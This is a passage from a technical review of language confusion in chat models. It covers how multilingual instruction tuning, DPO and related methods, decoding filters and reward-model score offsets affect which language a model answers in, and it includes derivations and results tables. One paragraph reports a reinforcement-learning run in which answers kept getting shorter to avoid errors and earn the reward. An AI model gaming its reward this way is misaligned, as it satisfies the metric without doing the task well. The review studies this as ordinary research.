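In *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023) looked for the minimum share of non-English data needed. They began with 3,200 English conversations from Open Assistant and replaced 200 at a time with conversations in another language, starting with Spanish, then Russian, German, Chinese and French. The total amount of training data stayed the same, and each added language made up about 6% of it. They tested Llama 2 7B on 300 translated prompts and had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, rate the helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 6. They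 automatically gave a 1 to any answer in the wrong language, because GPT-3.5 sometimes overlooked the mismatch.

Adding Spanish alone greatly improved scores in most languages, including many absent from the tuning data. With Russian added as well, scores levelled off, and further languages brought no substantial gain, even in those languages. The pattern held for Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B and Falcon 7B, another English-centred model, although Llama 2 70B usually needed only two tuning languages where the smaller model needed three. Kew and colleagues conclude that two or three languages are necessary and sufficient for English-centred models.

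They also tested whether the added conversations helped because they covered new topics. When they replaced the original Spanish, Russian and other non-English examples with machine translations of the English ones, the results did not differ significantly. A fixed number of non-English examples also helped more when it covered more languages. Both results suggest that the improvement comes from the contrast between languages.

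Kew and colleagues connect this to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining and that instruction tuning mainly selects a style of output. They add that a little multilingual data teaches the model a simple mapping from the language of the prompt to the language of the answer. An experiment by Marchisio and colleagues supports the idea that the base model is already capable of this. When they put five example question-and-answer pairs before each prompt, none in the language of the test question, the LPR of Command R's base model rose to 99.0 without further training.

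Kew and colleagues found that the tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model wrote text in Greek, Hindi and Icelandic that passed language identification but was mostly nonsense. Llama 2's pretraining data contained very little of these languages. A model can therefore score close to 100% on answering in the right language while having almost no command of it. By contrast, the model transferred well to Bulgarian and Slovenian, although they made up only about 0.02% and 0.01% of the documents in the pretraining data.

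The mapping also works less well when the prompt mixes languages. Kew and colleagues tested this on sentence simplification, using instructions that didn't name a language. They either translated the instruction into the sentence's language or left it in English above a sentence in, say, German. Scores that penalised answers in a different language from the sentence were clearly lower with English instructions, and tuning on more languages did not close the gap. Mixed prompts make it less obvious which language the user wants, and the English instruction seems to make an English answer more likely.

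### PaLM 2 and the role of pretraining

English tuning does not produce this default in every model. Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, used PaLM 2, a Google model whose pretraining covered hundreds of languages. They translated 4,640 English instructions and answers into 11 other languages and tuned 12 models, each on a single language. They then read a sample of 20 answers to prompts in each language, all from models tuned on a different language. Of these 240 answers, 239 were in the language of the prompt.

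One failure in 240 is about 0.4%, against 46% for Llama 2 7B after English Alpaca. With only 20 answers per language, a weakness in one language could go unnoticed. The sample also pools answers from models tuned on each of the 12 languages, so only some came from the model tuned on English. Even so, a shift as large as Llama 2's would have been hard to miss. PaLM 2's single-language tuning data was consistent with the same two rules, but the model answered in the language of the prompt.

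Shaham and colleagues suggest that PaLM 2's multilingual pretraining explains the difference. Llama 2's pretraining data were about 90% English, and no other identified language reached 0.2%. Pretraining on long passages in many languages gives a model more evidence that text tends to continue in the language in which it began, and tuning may override that pattern less easily. The two experiments also used different instruction data and training settings, so the comparison cannot establish that pretraining caused the difference.

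Zhang and colleagues also tuned BLOOM, an open model with deliberately multilingual pretraining, on the same English Alpaca data. On average, 74.6% of its answers were in the language of the prompt. The average was 97.4% for French, Spanish, Portuguese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Chinese, which BLOOM's developers had included in its pretraining data, and 40.4% for German, Japanese, Korean and Swedish, which they had not. Pretraining is the most likely reason for the gap, because the model, instruction data and training settings were the same for both groups. Some of the gap may simply reflect an inability to write in the missing languages.

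However, multilingual pretraining does not always protect a model. Cohere built Command R for multilingual use, but English tuning reduced its pass rate on the Arabic prompts from 94.9% in the base model to 54.1%. Good coverage in pretraining seems to make a model more resistant to English-only tuning, but the amount and kind of tuning must matter as well. Kew and colleagues' use of "necessary" therefore applies to the English-centred models they tested, not to chat models in general.

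In their best-known finding, Shaham and colleagues clearly improved PaLM 2's answers in 11 languages other than English by replacing 40 English tuning examples, about 1% of the set, with examples spread over those languages. When they repeated the experiment with only five added languages, the answers also improved in six others that were absent from the tuning data. The English-tuned model was already replying in the right language, so this was mostly a gain in quality and does not show that 40 examples would correct a model that defaults to English.

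### Where in an answer the language changes

A model can fail by answering a Chinese prompt in English from the first word, or by putting a stray English word in the middle of a Chinese answer. Marchisio and colleagues studied the second failure by generating answers to 15 Chinese prompts with the finished Command R and inspecting each of the roughly 1,500 tokens. They found English in five of the answers and marked nine confusion points, where an answer wrongly switched from Chinese to English.

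They calculated the entropy of the model's probabilities, −Σ p log p, at each token. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. It averaged 1.23 at the confusion points and 0.36 elsewhere. Nucleus sampling could choose from an average of 3.6 tokens at the confusion points and 1.6 elsewhere. In one example, the English word "called" was the third most likely token but had a 22% chance of selection.

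Answers with and without a language switch had almost the same average entropy, so the uncertainty was limited to particular points in the text. Marchisio and colleagues suspect that some non-English words appeared too rarely in the training data for the model to give them a reliably high probability, which leaves room for an English word to be chosen instead. Nine confusion points in one language are too few to confirm or rule out this explanation.

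Less random sampling reduces stray words, as we would expect if they come from unlucky draws. Command R's WPR averaged 97.2 over six non-Latin-script languages when the model always took the most likely token, and 86.5 at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. At that temperature, WPR for Japanese and Chinese fell to about 75. Average LPR changed much less, from 98.8 to 96.8.

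Less random sampling cannot fix a model whose most likely answer is in English. Zhang and colleagues always took the most likely token when they tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, and only 18.1% of its answers were in the language of the prompt. For prompts in Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, none were. Since the most likely answer in these cases was in English, more randomness would if anything have produced a few more answers in the right language.

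A language model passes each token through a stack of layers before it predicts the next one. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schuetze (2025) examined confusion points with TunedLens, a tool that estimates what a model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. They found that the confusion arises because the prediction fails to move into the target language in the final layers.

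Nie and colleagues then compared an English-centred model with a version tuned on several languages, and used the differences to select a small number of neurons. Editing these neurons greatly reduced language confusion while largely preserving the model's general ability and fluency. In many languages, the improvement matched that from multilingual tuning. Because this was an intervention, it is stronger evidence of a cause than a plot of hidden vectors would be. The result also suggests that the English default depends on a small part of the network, which would help explain why so little data can change that default.

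### Fixes that need no multilingual answers

Since multilingual examples work so well, other fixes are useful mainly where such examples are missing or retraining is impractical. Nie and colleagues' version of neuron editing needs a multilingually tuned model for comparison. Zhang and colleagues propose two methods that don't need one, one for training and one for generation.

The training method penalises English answers where they would be wrong. It takes an English instruction from Alpaca, adds a short request such as "Répondre en français", and keeps the English answer as an example of what not to write. With r for the added request, the extra loss is

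−log(1 − P(y | x, r))

This penalty is close to zero when the English answer is improbable and grows without limit as the answer's probability approaches 1. The formula applies it to the whole answer, but unlikelihood training, the technique it is based on, normally applies it to each token because the probability of a long answer as a whole is already tiny.

With this penalty, the share of matching answers from Llama 2 7B rose from 54.0% to 96.4% and stayed stable throughout training instead of falling. For BLOOM, it rose from 74.6% to 89.6%. The penalty gives the model no correct French answers to learn from, so the ability to write them must come from pretraining. This is further evidence that English tuning suppresses replies in other languages without erasing the ability to produce them.

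The method still uses some multilingual data. The short requests were in the same ten languages that Zhang and colleagues used for testing, so their results do not show how well it would work in other languages. The quality of English answers from Llama 2 7B also fell slightly, from 1.99 to 1.94 on a scale of 0 to 3.

The generation method leaves the chat model unchanged and consults the base model at every token. In simplified form, it chooses the token with the highest value of

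π_chat(token) × π_base(token)

and considers only tokens that the base model rates at least 1% as likely as its own favourite. Suppose that, at the start of a reply to a German question, the chat model gives the English word "To" a probability of 70% and the German word "Um" 30%, while the base model gives them 10% and 90%. The products are 0.07 and 0.27, so the answer starts in German. Later tokens then have a German beginning to continue.

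With the base model's help, Llama 2 Chat's share of matching answers rose from 18.1% to 72.6%. Adding an explicit request for the language raised it to 91.9%, whereas the best-placed request without the base model's help achieved only 55.9%. The request's wording and position mattered a great deal. A standing instruction that named the user's language and said the assistant always speaks it worked in 42.3% of cases, and an English request such as "Answer in French" inside the user's message worked in 31.4%.

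This method has greater drawbacks than the penalty because it requires running two models and weakens some of the gains from post-training. On English prompts, 8.6% of Llama 2 Chat's answers were no longer in English, and average answer quality fell from 2.93 to 2.50.

### From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1

The scores for Llama 2, Llama 3 and the first Command R models are now out of date. Between Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 that July, the average LPR of Meta's 70-billion-parameter chat model on monolingual prompts rose from 46.0 to 99.0. In Korean it rose from 0 to 100, and in Arabic from 21.7 to 98.9. Marchisio and colleagues did not investigate what Meta had changed, but the speed of the improvement fits the evidence that the default is easy to correct.

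By then, the Command models and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o all scored between 98.6 and 99.3 on the same prompts. At that level, the monolingual test can hardly distinguish the models, and some of the remaining errors may come from the language identifier. Indonesian, which is very close to Malay, had the lowest score for most of these models.

In 2024, chat models still sometimes failed to answer in another language when explicitly asked to. Llama 3.1 averaged 81.4 on such requests, but only 51.5 for Korean and 59.4 for Japanese, and many of its failures were answers in English. The best model in the comparison, an updated Command R+ from August 2024, scored 95.4, and GPT-4o scored 92.4. On the most complex prompts, GPT-4o fell to 82.1 and Llama 3.1 to 67.7. These prompts were also much longer, but Marchisio and colleagues found no clear link between length and failure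 among them, and attribute the difficulty to complexity. In November 2025, Nie and colleagues still described language confusion as a critical challenge, especially for English-centred models.

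## How preference tuning changes the language of answers

Instruction tuning trains a model to imitate one good answer to each prompt, including the language of that answer. Preference tuning instead trains it on the difference between two answers, so its effect on language depends largely on whether both are in the same language. In most public preference data, they are.

### What a preference pair can teach

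The DPO loss for one pair is −log σ(m), where the margin m measures how far training has moved the preferred answer ahead of the rejected one. Let p be the share of a language among the model's answers to the prompt, and q an answer's own share within its language. If ℓ⁺ and ℓ⁻ are the languages of the two answers and a subscript 0 marks the reference model, the margin splits into a language term and a content term:

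m = β [log(p(ℓ⁺) / p₀(ℓ⁺)) − log(p(ℓ⁻) / p₀(ℓ⁻))] + β [log(q(y⁺) / q₀(y⁺)) − log(q(y⁻) / q₀(y⁻))]

If both answers are in Korean, the first bracket subtracts a number from itself, so it is zero however often the model answers in Korean, and only the content term remains. If the preferred answer is in Korean and the rejected one in English, the first bracket is the change in the log odds of Korean over English. The loss then falls as those odds rise, even if the content of the answers stays the same.

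In the table's small example, a model has three possible answers to a Korean prompt: A and B are in Korean, and C is in English. The last two columns give the loss, with β = 0.1, for the preference pairs A over B and A over C.

| Change from the reference model | A | B | C | Korean in total | Loss, A over B | Loss, A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% | 20% | 80% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
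| A gains what B loses | 64% | 16% | 20% | 80% | 0.626 | 0.670 |
| C gains what B loses | 40% | 10% | 50% | 50% | 0.626 | 0.740 |
| A and B gain what C loses | 45% | 45% | 10% | 90% | 0.693 | 0.653 |

The all-Korean pair has the same loss whether A or C gains the probability that B loses, because A ends up four times as likely as B in both cases. But the model still answers in Korean 80% of the time if A gains it, and only 50% if C does. A pure shift towards Korean doesn't change this pair's loss, but it lowers the loss for the Korean–English pair, while a shift towards English raises it.

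The cancellation doesn't guarantee that the language mix stays the same, because the same parameters produce both p and q. A model with one adjustable score per answer shows this. Training on A over B raises A's score, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's alone. Suppose the three answers start at 10%, 70% and 20%, and training doubles A's weight and halves B's. The weights are then 20, 35 and 20, or 27%, 47% and 27% after rescaling. C, the only English answer, has risen from 20% to 27%, although it wasn't in the training pair. If the answers start at 40%, 40% and 20%, the same step lowers English to 17%. The derivation alone therefore doesn't determine which way the language will drift.

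If the preference data is English-only, all the prompts are in English, so any change in how the model answers Korean prompts must carry over from training on English ones.

When the two answers in a preference pair are in different languages, training on the pair directly affects which language the model chooses, but not always as intended. Under the HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines, a flawless English answer to a Chinese prompt ranks above a Chinese answer with enough mistakes. The annotator prefers the English answer for its content, but DPO on that pair also makes the model more likely to answer the prompt in English.

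Reward models have a similar limitation. Adding a fixed amount to the score of every Korean answer doesn't change which of two Korean answers scores higher, so labels that only compare answers in the same language cannot determine that amount.

### Preference tuning in a controlled run

Marchisio and colleagues then preference-tuned the two models they had trained from the Command R base model. They used English preference data for the English-tuned model and a mix that was 50% multilingual for the multilingually tuned one. The table gives average scores for monolingual prompts and for English prompts with an explicit instruction to answer in another language.

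| Training | LPR, monolingual | LPR, explicit request | WPR, monolingual | WPR, explicit request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English SFT | 77.8 | 78.3 | 96.2 | 91.7 |
| + English preference tuning | 74.3 | 85.7 | 90.9 | 87.4 |
| Multilingual SFT | 98.3 | 78.2 | 95.5 | 90.0 |
| + multilingual preference tuning | 98.9 | 89.4 | 93.4 | 86.9 |

English preference tuning lowered the monolingual LPR by 3.5 points, a small change compared with the effect of the instruction data. The drop was uneven across languages. Hindi fell from 59.6 to 46.0, Turkish from 64.0 to 51.0 and Indonesian from 89.0 to 80.0, and these three account for about two thirds of the net decline. Arabic and Russian barely changed, and Spanish rose by 2.4 points. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if the preference pairs didn't directly train the model to choose one language over another and the drift was a side effect,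 though other explanations would also fit.

When prompts explicitly requested a language, LPR rose by 7.4 points after English preference tuning and by 11.2 after multilingual preference tuning. These requests are English instructions, so a model that learns to follow English instructions more closely should also follow "Reply in Turkish" more closely. Like English instruction tuning, English preference tuning made the model slightly worse at inferring which language to use and clearly better at following a request for one.

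Stray words became more common after both English and multilingual preference tuning. WPR fell in 21 of 24 comparisons (six languages, two data mixes and two kinds of prompt), stayed the same in two and rose by 0.1 in one. For monolingual prompts, the largest drop after English preference tuning was in Russian, from 100 to 89.6. After multilingual preference tuning, nearly all of the drop came from Russian (99.0 to 91.8) and Korean (97.9 to 93.0), while Arabic, Hindi and Japanese were essentially unchanged.

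Some of these differences are not much larger than the variation between repeated samples. When Marchisio and colleagues sampled answers from the finished Command R five times, its average LPR on monolingual prompts ranged from 98.3 to 98.8 and its WPR from 95.1 to 96.5. The 5.3-point fall in WPR after English preference tuning is much larger than that spread. The 2.1-point fall after multilingual preference tuning is less certain, and the 0.6-point rise in LPR could easily be chance. Repeated sampling also doesn't show how much the scores would vary if the researchers trained the model again.

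### Why stray words become more common

If both answers in a pair are entirely in Korean, the pair has no stray foreign words to penalise. This explains why preference tuning may not remove such words, but not why it adds them.

DPO tends to lower the probability of both answers in a pair. Marchisio and colleagues conjecture that if training makes common words less likely, rare or unseen tokens become relatively more likely, and some of these will be in the wrong language. They say that this needs further study.

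The conjecture does not fit their own English run well. The stray words counted here are English, and common English words make up most of English preference data, so under the conjecture they should become less likely, not more. It fits multilingual pairs better, because common Korean or Russian words could lose probability there and leave more of it for English ones.

Other explanations are possible, though nobody has tested them in this experiment. The preferred answers may have contained stray English words, since labellers who judge helpfulness can easily overlook one. Preference-tuned models also tend to write longer answers, which have more chances to fail, although the benchmark's 100-token limit restricts this effect. For explicit requests, more answers passed at line level after preference tuning and so counted towards WPR. These additional answers may have been borderline cases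 with more stray words.

Another kind of error, stray characters from unrelated scripts, supports the conjecture better. In *OLA*, Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026) looked for these in answers to prompts that mix Korean and English. They excluded Latin letters and Chinese characters, which can be legitimate in Korean text. When the prompts were Korean sentences with English words in them, the share of answers with stray characters was 0.24% for the Olmo 3 base model, 1.88% after instruction tuning, 7.77% after DPO and 10.25% after a final stage of RL with verifiable rewards. DPO raised the count from 16 to 66 out of about 850 answers.

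Most of the intruding characters were Cyrillic, followed by Devanagari, the script of Hindi, and Japanese. In an answer about Korea's Liberation Day, the DPO model wrote the Russian word for "colonialism" in a mixture of Cyrillic and Korean letters, though neither the user nor the task had anything to do with Russian. Such errors would be expected if probability shifts from common tokens to rare ones, but Oh and colleagues counted them without tracing their cause.

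DPO also raised the share for English sentences containing Korean words, from 0.64% to 3.45%. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, the share on the Korean sentences was 0.24% for the base model and 2.00% for the chat model. The chat model had undergone both instruction tuning and RLHF, so this comparison cannot separate their effects.

### Preferring Korean answers to English ones

Developers can use the first bracket of the margin deliberately by making language the main difference between the two answers. Lee, Woo and colleagues (2025) did this for Korean in *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs*. They suspected that ordinary training leads to language confusion because it rewards the right token without explicitly penalising text that mixes languages.

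As a first check, they followed two model families, SmolLM2 and OLMo 2, through pretraining and measured the loss on clean Korean answers and on mixed-language ones. Both losses fell steadily, so the models were learning to predict both kinds of answer. The gap between the losses was no wider in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 than in the 1-billion-parameter version.

Lee and colleagues then built three sets of Korean prompts, each prompt with a preferred answer in Korean. In one set, they made the rejected answers by inserting translated English or Chinese words at random positions in Korean text. The set they used for training had about 10,000 examples, with rejected answers entirely in English. They discarded pairs whose answers differed too much in length.

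They trained instruction-tuned versions of SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, and OLMo 2, with 7 billion. Their main method was ORPO, which combines the ordinary instruction-tuning loss on the preferred answer with a penalty on the rejected one. So, unlike DPO, ORPO rewards the model for making the Korean answer likely in absolute terms, not just relative to the English one.

Each model answered 1,000 prompts three times at each of three temperatures. The table shows the average share of OLMo 2's sentences in which at least 90% of the words are Korean. Lee and colleagues call this share LPR, but it is more lenient than the Language Confusion Benchmark's measure of the same name.

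| Training | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original chat model | 93.79% | 86.84% | 30.44% |
| SFT on the Korean answers | 99.88% | 99.97% | 99.15% |
| ORPO | 99.92% | 99.95% | 98.81% |
| DPO | 98.47% | 97.91% | 88.97% |

ORPO worked very well, but so did plain SFT on the same Korean answers, without any rejected answers. The results don't support the idea that models need an explicit penalty. The penalty did change the models' probabilities. On data not used in training, ORPO produced the largest gap in loss between clean and mixed answers of all the methods, but the larger gap made almost no difference to what the models wrote.

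DPO came last in both families. Lee and colleagues did not investigate why, but the derivation suggests a possible reason. DPO's loss falls when the Korean answer becomes more likely relative to the English one, even if both lose probability to something else, such as mixed text. Such unlikely text comes up more often at high temperature, which is also where DPO did worst.

Lee and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy on a Korean multiple-choice test of general knowledge, history and vocabulary. They left out harder reasoning tests because the models were small. Because all the training data was in Korean, the models could have learned either to always answer in Korean or to match the language of the prompt. Telling which would require a test with English prompts.

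### Correcting single tokens

When DPO trains on a preference pair, it lowers the probability of the whole rejected answer, even if that answer has 200 good Korean words and one stray Ukrainian one. *TLPO*, from researchers at the Korean company Samsung SDS, describes a method that trains only at the point where the answer switches to the wrong language.

The model first answers a prompt. If the answer is clean, the method skips it. Otherwise, a program finds the first token in a wrong language and lists the 16 tokens that the model considered most likely at that point. For each candidate, the model writes three more tokens, because a single character can take several tokens to complete, and the program checks whether the result contains the wrong language. Each candidate t then gets a training signal, called its advantage:

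A(t) = π(t) × (R(t) − μ) / Z

R(t) is the candidate's reward, which depends only on whether the candidate leads to the wrong language. μ is the average reward weighted by probability, and Z scales the signals so that their absolute values add up to 1. A positive advantage makes a token more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose the only candidates are two Korean tokens with probabilities of 50% and 20% and a Ukrainian token with 30%. If the Korean tokens have a reward of 1 and the Ukrainian one a reward of 0, μ is 0.7 and the advantages are about 0.36, 0.14 and −0.50. The two Korean tokens share the gain in proportion to their original probabilities. This is meant to remove the error while changing the model's other habits as little as possible.

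The Samsung researchers tested the method on four open chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. They ran every experiment under two rules, one that ignored English words in the answers and one that counted them as errors. The table gives the average share of answers with no wrong-language word, and the average accuracy on a range of tests in English and the target languages.

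| Training | Clean answers, English ignored | Accuracy | Clean answers, English an error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original chat model | 96.7% | 58.4% | 63.3% | 58.2% |
| SFT | 99.1% | 50.7% | 47.2% | 50.7% |
| DPO | 98.3% | 55.9% | 72.7% | 54.6% |
| ORPO | 97.3% | 55.1% | 69.8% | 54.6% |
| TLPO | 99.2% | 58.1% | 77.6% | 56.2% |

When English was ignored, SFT removed wrong-language words about as well as TLPO did, but it lowered accuracy by 7.6 points, compared with 0.3 for TLPO. On English arithmetic problems, accuracy fell from 78.5% to 59.4% after SFT but rose slightly after TLPO. Part of SFT's loss may be due to the data, since SFT trains the model to copy the answers in its training set, whereas TLPO chooses among tokens the model already produces. ORPO lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, which suggests that the Korean knowledge test used by Lee and colleagues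 was too narrow to detect such losses.

Treating English as an error made the task much harder. TLPO still had the best average, but nearly a quarter of its answers contained a wrong-language word and accuracy fell by 2 points. DPO did slightly better than TLPO when prompts explicitly requested a language, and both DPO and ORPO did better on a translated knowledge test. The Samsung researchers attribute the lost accuracy to suppressing English, the language of much of the models' knowledge. English words in Korean answers are often abbreviations or technical terms that a Korean reader would expect, so a training rule that forbids them all penalises good answers too.

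The researchers also tried ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a clean answer and −1 for any other. They dropped it because the answers kept getting shorter during training. A shorter answer has fewer chances to contain an error, so this was probably an easy way to earn the reward.

In a test with eight candidate tokens, three of them in the wrong language, TLPO also lowered the probability of wrong-language tokens that were not among the candidates. This shows directly how the effects of training can spread through shared parameters. The spread was useful here, but it can also cause training on content to change the language of answers.

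Another option is to leave the model unchanged and block wrong-language tokens during generation. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) reports that such a filter reduced language confusion about tenfold in models that answer without a reasoning trace, with no loss in task performance. The filter sometimes blocks legitimate English too. Where human checkers had approved a switch into English, Qwen3-8B with the filter still switched 86.7% of the time.

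### Prompts that leave the language open

All these methods assume the right language is known. When a user mixes languages, the model first has to work out which one the user wants. Oh and colleagues examined 335 logged ChatGPT conversations in which users mixed Korean and English, and found that users specified a language for the answer in only 45.

Anthropic's published constitution describes how its Claude models should behave. The company asks them to respect standards that users hold but do not state, and gives the example of a programmer who probably doesn't want the code switched to another programming language. It also asks Claude to request clarification when a prompt is genuinely ambiguous.

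Instructions from operators, Anthropic's term for businesses that build on a model, can make it unclear which language the model should answer in. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, a commentary, discusses an operator who tells Claude to speak only in formal English. If a user then writes in French, the instruction could be about tone, language or both. The commentary advises operators who want English regardless to say that the rule applies even if users write in another language or ask for one. NVIDIA's guidelines for HelpSteer3-Preference annotators are more specific and normally require an answer in the language of the prompt, but that rule doesn't determine which language to use when a prompt mixes several.

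To build their benchmark, Oh and colleagues asked six native speakers, three of English and three of Korean, to read mixed prompts and choose the language they would expect in reply. They kept a prompt if at least two of the speakers agreed. For more than 90% of the prompts, the speakers said that an answer in the wrong language would bother them enough that they would specify the language next time or reject the answer.

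The benchmark's simple prompts are sentences in one language with a few words from the other, such as an English question about doing a "워밍업 세트" (warm-up set). People expect an answer to these in the language that supplies the grammar. The complex prompts pair an instruction in one language with a text in the other. People expect a summary or explanation of the text in the language of the instruction, but an edit or continuation in the language of the text.

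Five chat models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, answered in the expected language 61% to 86% of the time on simple prompts and 58% to 68% on complex ones. When the prompt named the language, all five almost always used it, so they could write in the expected language but often failed to infer it.

Most errors on simple prompts were answers in another language when English was expected. Korean sentences containing English words nearly always got Korean answers, but when English sentences contained Korean words, GPT-5.1 answered in English only about a quarter of the time. That share was 8.8% with Chinese words and 16.9% with Indonesian words. Indonesian uses the Latin alphabet, so an unfamiliar script cannot be the whole explanation.

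The models seemed to rely on superficial cues. They were more likely to answer in Korean when more of the prompt's characters were Korean and when its last word was Korean, while the language of the first word made no difference. Oh and colleagues suggest that mixed prompts in the training data mostly have non-English answers. This is plausible because Koreans often use English words in Korean sentences, but few people use Korean words in English sentences. A model that answered in Korean whenever a prompt contained any Korean would then be right for almost every training example.

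In both the Qwen 2.5 and Olmo families, models with instruction and preference tuning answered these prompts in Korean more often than their base models and did worse when users expected English. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards partly reversed the shift. Post-training therefore does not always produce the English default seen in earlier chat models, since the bias on these prompts was toward Korean.

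### Rules in the prompt and a DPO remedy

Explaining the rule to the model is an unreliable remedy. Oh and colleagues added instructions telling the models how to choose the language, and in a further test also gave four worked examples. The table shows how often each model answered in English when given English sentences containing Korean words.

| Model | No guidance | Rules | Rules and four examples |
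|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.7% | 96.5% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.4% | 41.5% | 16.7% |
| Olmo 3.1 (DPO) | 57.4% | 34.1% | 38.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 75.2% | 26.0% | 2.7% |
| EXAONE 4 | 52.3% | 45.7% | 48.5% |

The rules solved the problem for Gemini but made all three open models worse, and adding examples lowered GPT-5.1's score below where it started. Asking the models to choose a language before answering often lowered their scores too. On average, more than 92% of the answers were in the language the model had chosen, so most of the errors came from choosing the wrong language.

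The other remedy was DPO on pairs of answers in different languages. Oh and colleagues wrote mixed prompts in the simple style and sampled answers from Olmo 3.1. They marked answers in the language of the prompt's grammar as preferred and answers in the other language as rejected. When the model produced no correct answer, they got one by asking for the language by name, then left that request out of the training prompt. This gave them 1,079 pairs, and one pass through the data took at most 17 updates.

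After this training, the model answered in English 66.3% of the time when an English sentence contained Korean words, up from 57.4%, and it still almost always answered Korean sentences in Korean. For English sentences with Chinese words, which were absent from the training data, the share of English answers rose from 32.5% to 49.1%. The paper's text gives slightly different figures, but they also show both shares rising. A small set of training pairs can therefore change which language a model answers in, and the effect can extend to a language absent from those pairs, as we would expect from the derivation.

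Oh and colleagues conclude that the errors come mainly from too little training of this kind rather than a basic limit of the models. The gains only partly support this, since a third of the English sentences with Korean words still got an answer in the wrong language. On the complex prompts, which were also absent from the training data, the score rose from 77.8% to 84.0% for Korean instructions with English text but fell from 47.9% to 43.8% for English instructions with Korean text. The right language for these prompts depends on whether the user wants the text explained or edited, and training pairs built from single mixed sentences do not teach that distinction.

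## How reward models and automated judges score different languages

If a reward model scores English answers higher than equally good Korean ones, RLHF pushes the chat model towards English. Preference pairs don't determine this difference when both answers are in the same language, so researchers have measured it in trained reward models and in automated judges, which are chat models prompted to grade answers. Some studies found higher scores for Greek and Hindi than for English, while others found that judges preferred English answers to those in other languages.

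### Why same-language pairs leave an offset open

Because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on score differences, a reward model trained on same-language pairs can add any amount that depends on the prompt and the answer's language:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x, ℓ(y))

Here ℓ(y) is the language of answer y, and c is that language's offset. The difference that enters the loss becomes

r′(x, y⁺) − r′(x, y⁻) = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) + c(x, ℓ(y⁺)) − c(x, ℓ(y⁻))

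When both answers are in the same language, the last two terms cancel. A reward model that adds 10 points to every English answer then fits the data exactly as well as one that adds nothing.

Statisticians call this a problem of identifiability. The comparisons can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each answer and a line between any two answers that someone has compared. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026), the comparisons determine all the scores, up to one shared constant, only if the lines connect all the points. If every comparison is between answers in the same language, the Korean and English answers to a prompt form separate groups, and the scores in each group can shift by a separate constant.

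A reward model is a neural network, so it assigns a score even to answers unlike any in its training data. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that the same limit still applies in a looser form, in that scores are meaningfully comparable only between answers, or features of answers, connected by similar training comparisons. The offset depends on pretraining and on how the network generalises, so two reward models that fit the same preference data equally well can have different offsets.

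The table shows how a reward model's bias toward English affects reinforcement learning. Suppose the reward model adds 1 point to English answers, and the chat model writes two answers to a Korean prompt. Many training algorithms compare each answer's score with the group's average, then make above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely.

| Languages of the two answers | Quality without the offset | Scores | Scores minus their average |
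|---|---|---|---|
| Korean and Korean | 2.0 and 1.5 | 2.0 and 1.5 | +0.25 and −0.25 |
| English and English | 2.0 and 1.5 | 3.0 and 2.5 | +0.25 and −0.25 |
| Korean and English | 2.0 and 1.5 | 2.0 and 2.5 | −0.25 and +0.25 |

The offset matters only when the answers are in different languages. The worse answer then wins because it is in English, and training rewards switching to English. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, also divides score differences by the spread of scores within the group. With only two answers, any gap, however small, therefore produces a training signal of the same size.

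Training can reward the chat model for writing in the other language only if the model sometimes does so already. If it answers Korean prompts in English 1% of the time, a group of 16 answers has about a 15% chance of including an English one. If the KL penalty β is small, even a small reward offset in favor of English can then greatly increase the share of English answers.

Developers can remove some of this freedom. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) adds a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls their average towards zero. The penalty was designed to make several reward models comparable, and it only partly solves the language problem. If all the answers to Korean prompts in the training data are in Korean, the penalty never applies to an English answer to a Korean prompt.

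### What pairwise accuracy can and cannot detect

Developers usually test a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which it gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) extended one such test, the English-language RewardBench, to 23 languages using Google Translate. People then checked the translations, and the team removed prompts with several errors or concepts that don't translate well. This left 2,869 pairs per language on chat, safety and reasoning.

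Every model tested did worse on average in the other languages than in English. Prompted judges lost 3 points on average and at most 6. Reward models that output a score lost more than 8 points on average, and the worst lost more than 13. The same was true of models trained with DPO, whose probabilities can serve as rewards. The ten best models lost an average of about 6 points on chat and safety but only about 2 on reasoning.

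The losses also varied by model and language. One reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 79.8% in Spanish and 64.0% in Hebrew, while GPT-4 Turbo stayed between 81.9% and 85.2% in every language. Accuracy rose with translation quality, so part of the gap comes from the test material.

A reward model with low accuracy in Hebrew gives a chat model poor guidance on what to write in Hebrew. But the two answers in each M-RewardBench pair are in the same language, so accuracy doesn't measure the offset. Adding 10 points to the score of every Hebrew answer would leave every result unchanged.

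### Scores for parallel content in 23 languages

Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, used the same material to compare the scores themselves. They gave four reward models and four prompted judges parallel prompts and answers in English and 22 other languages. The judges received instructions in the language of the material and graded each answer from 1 to 5.

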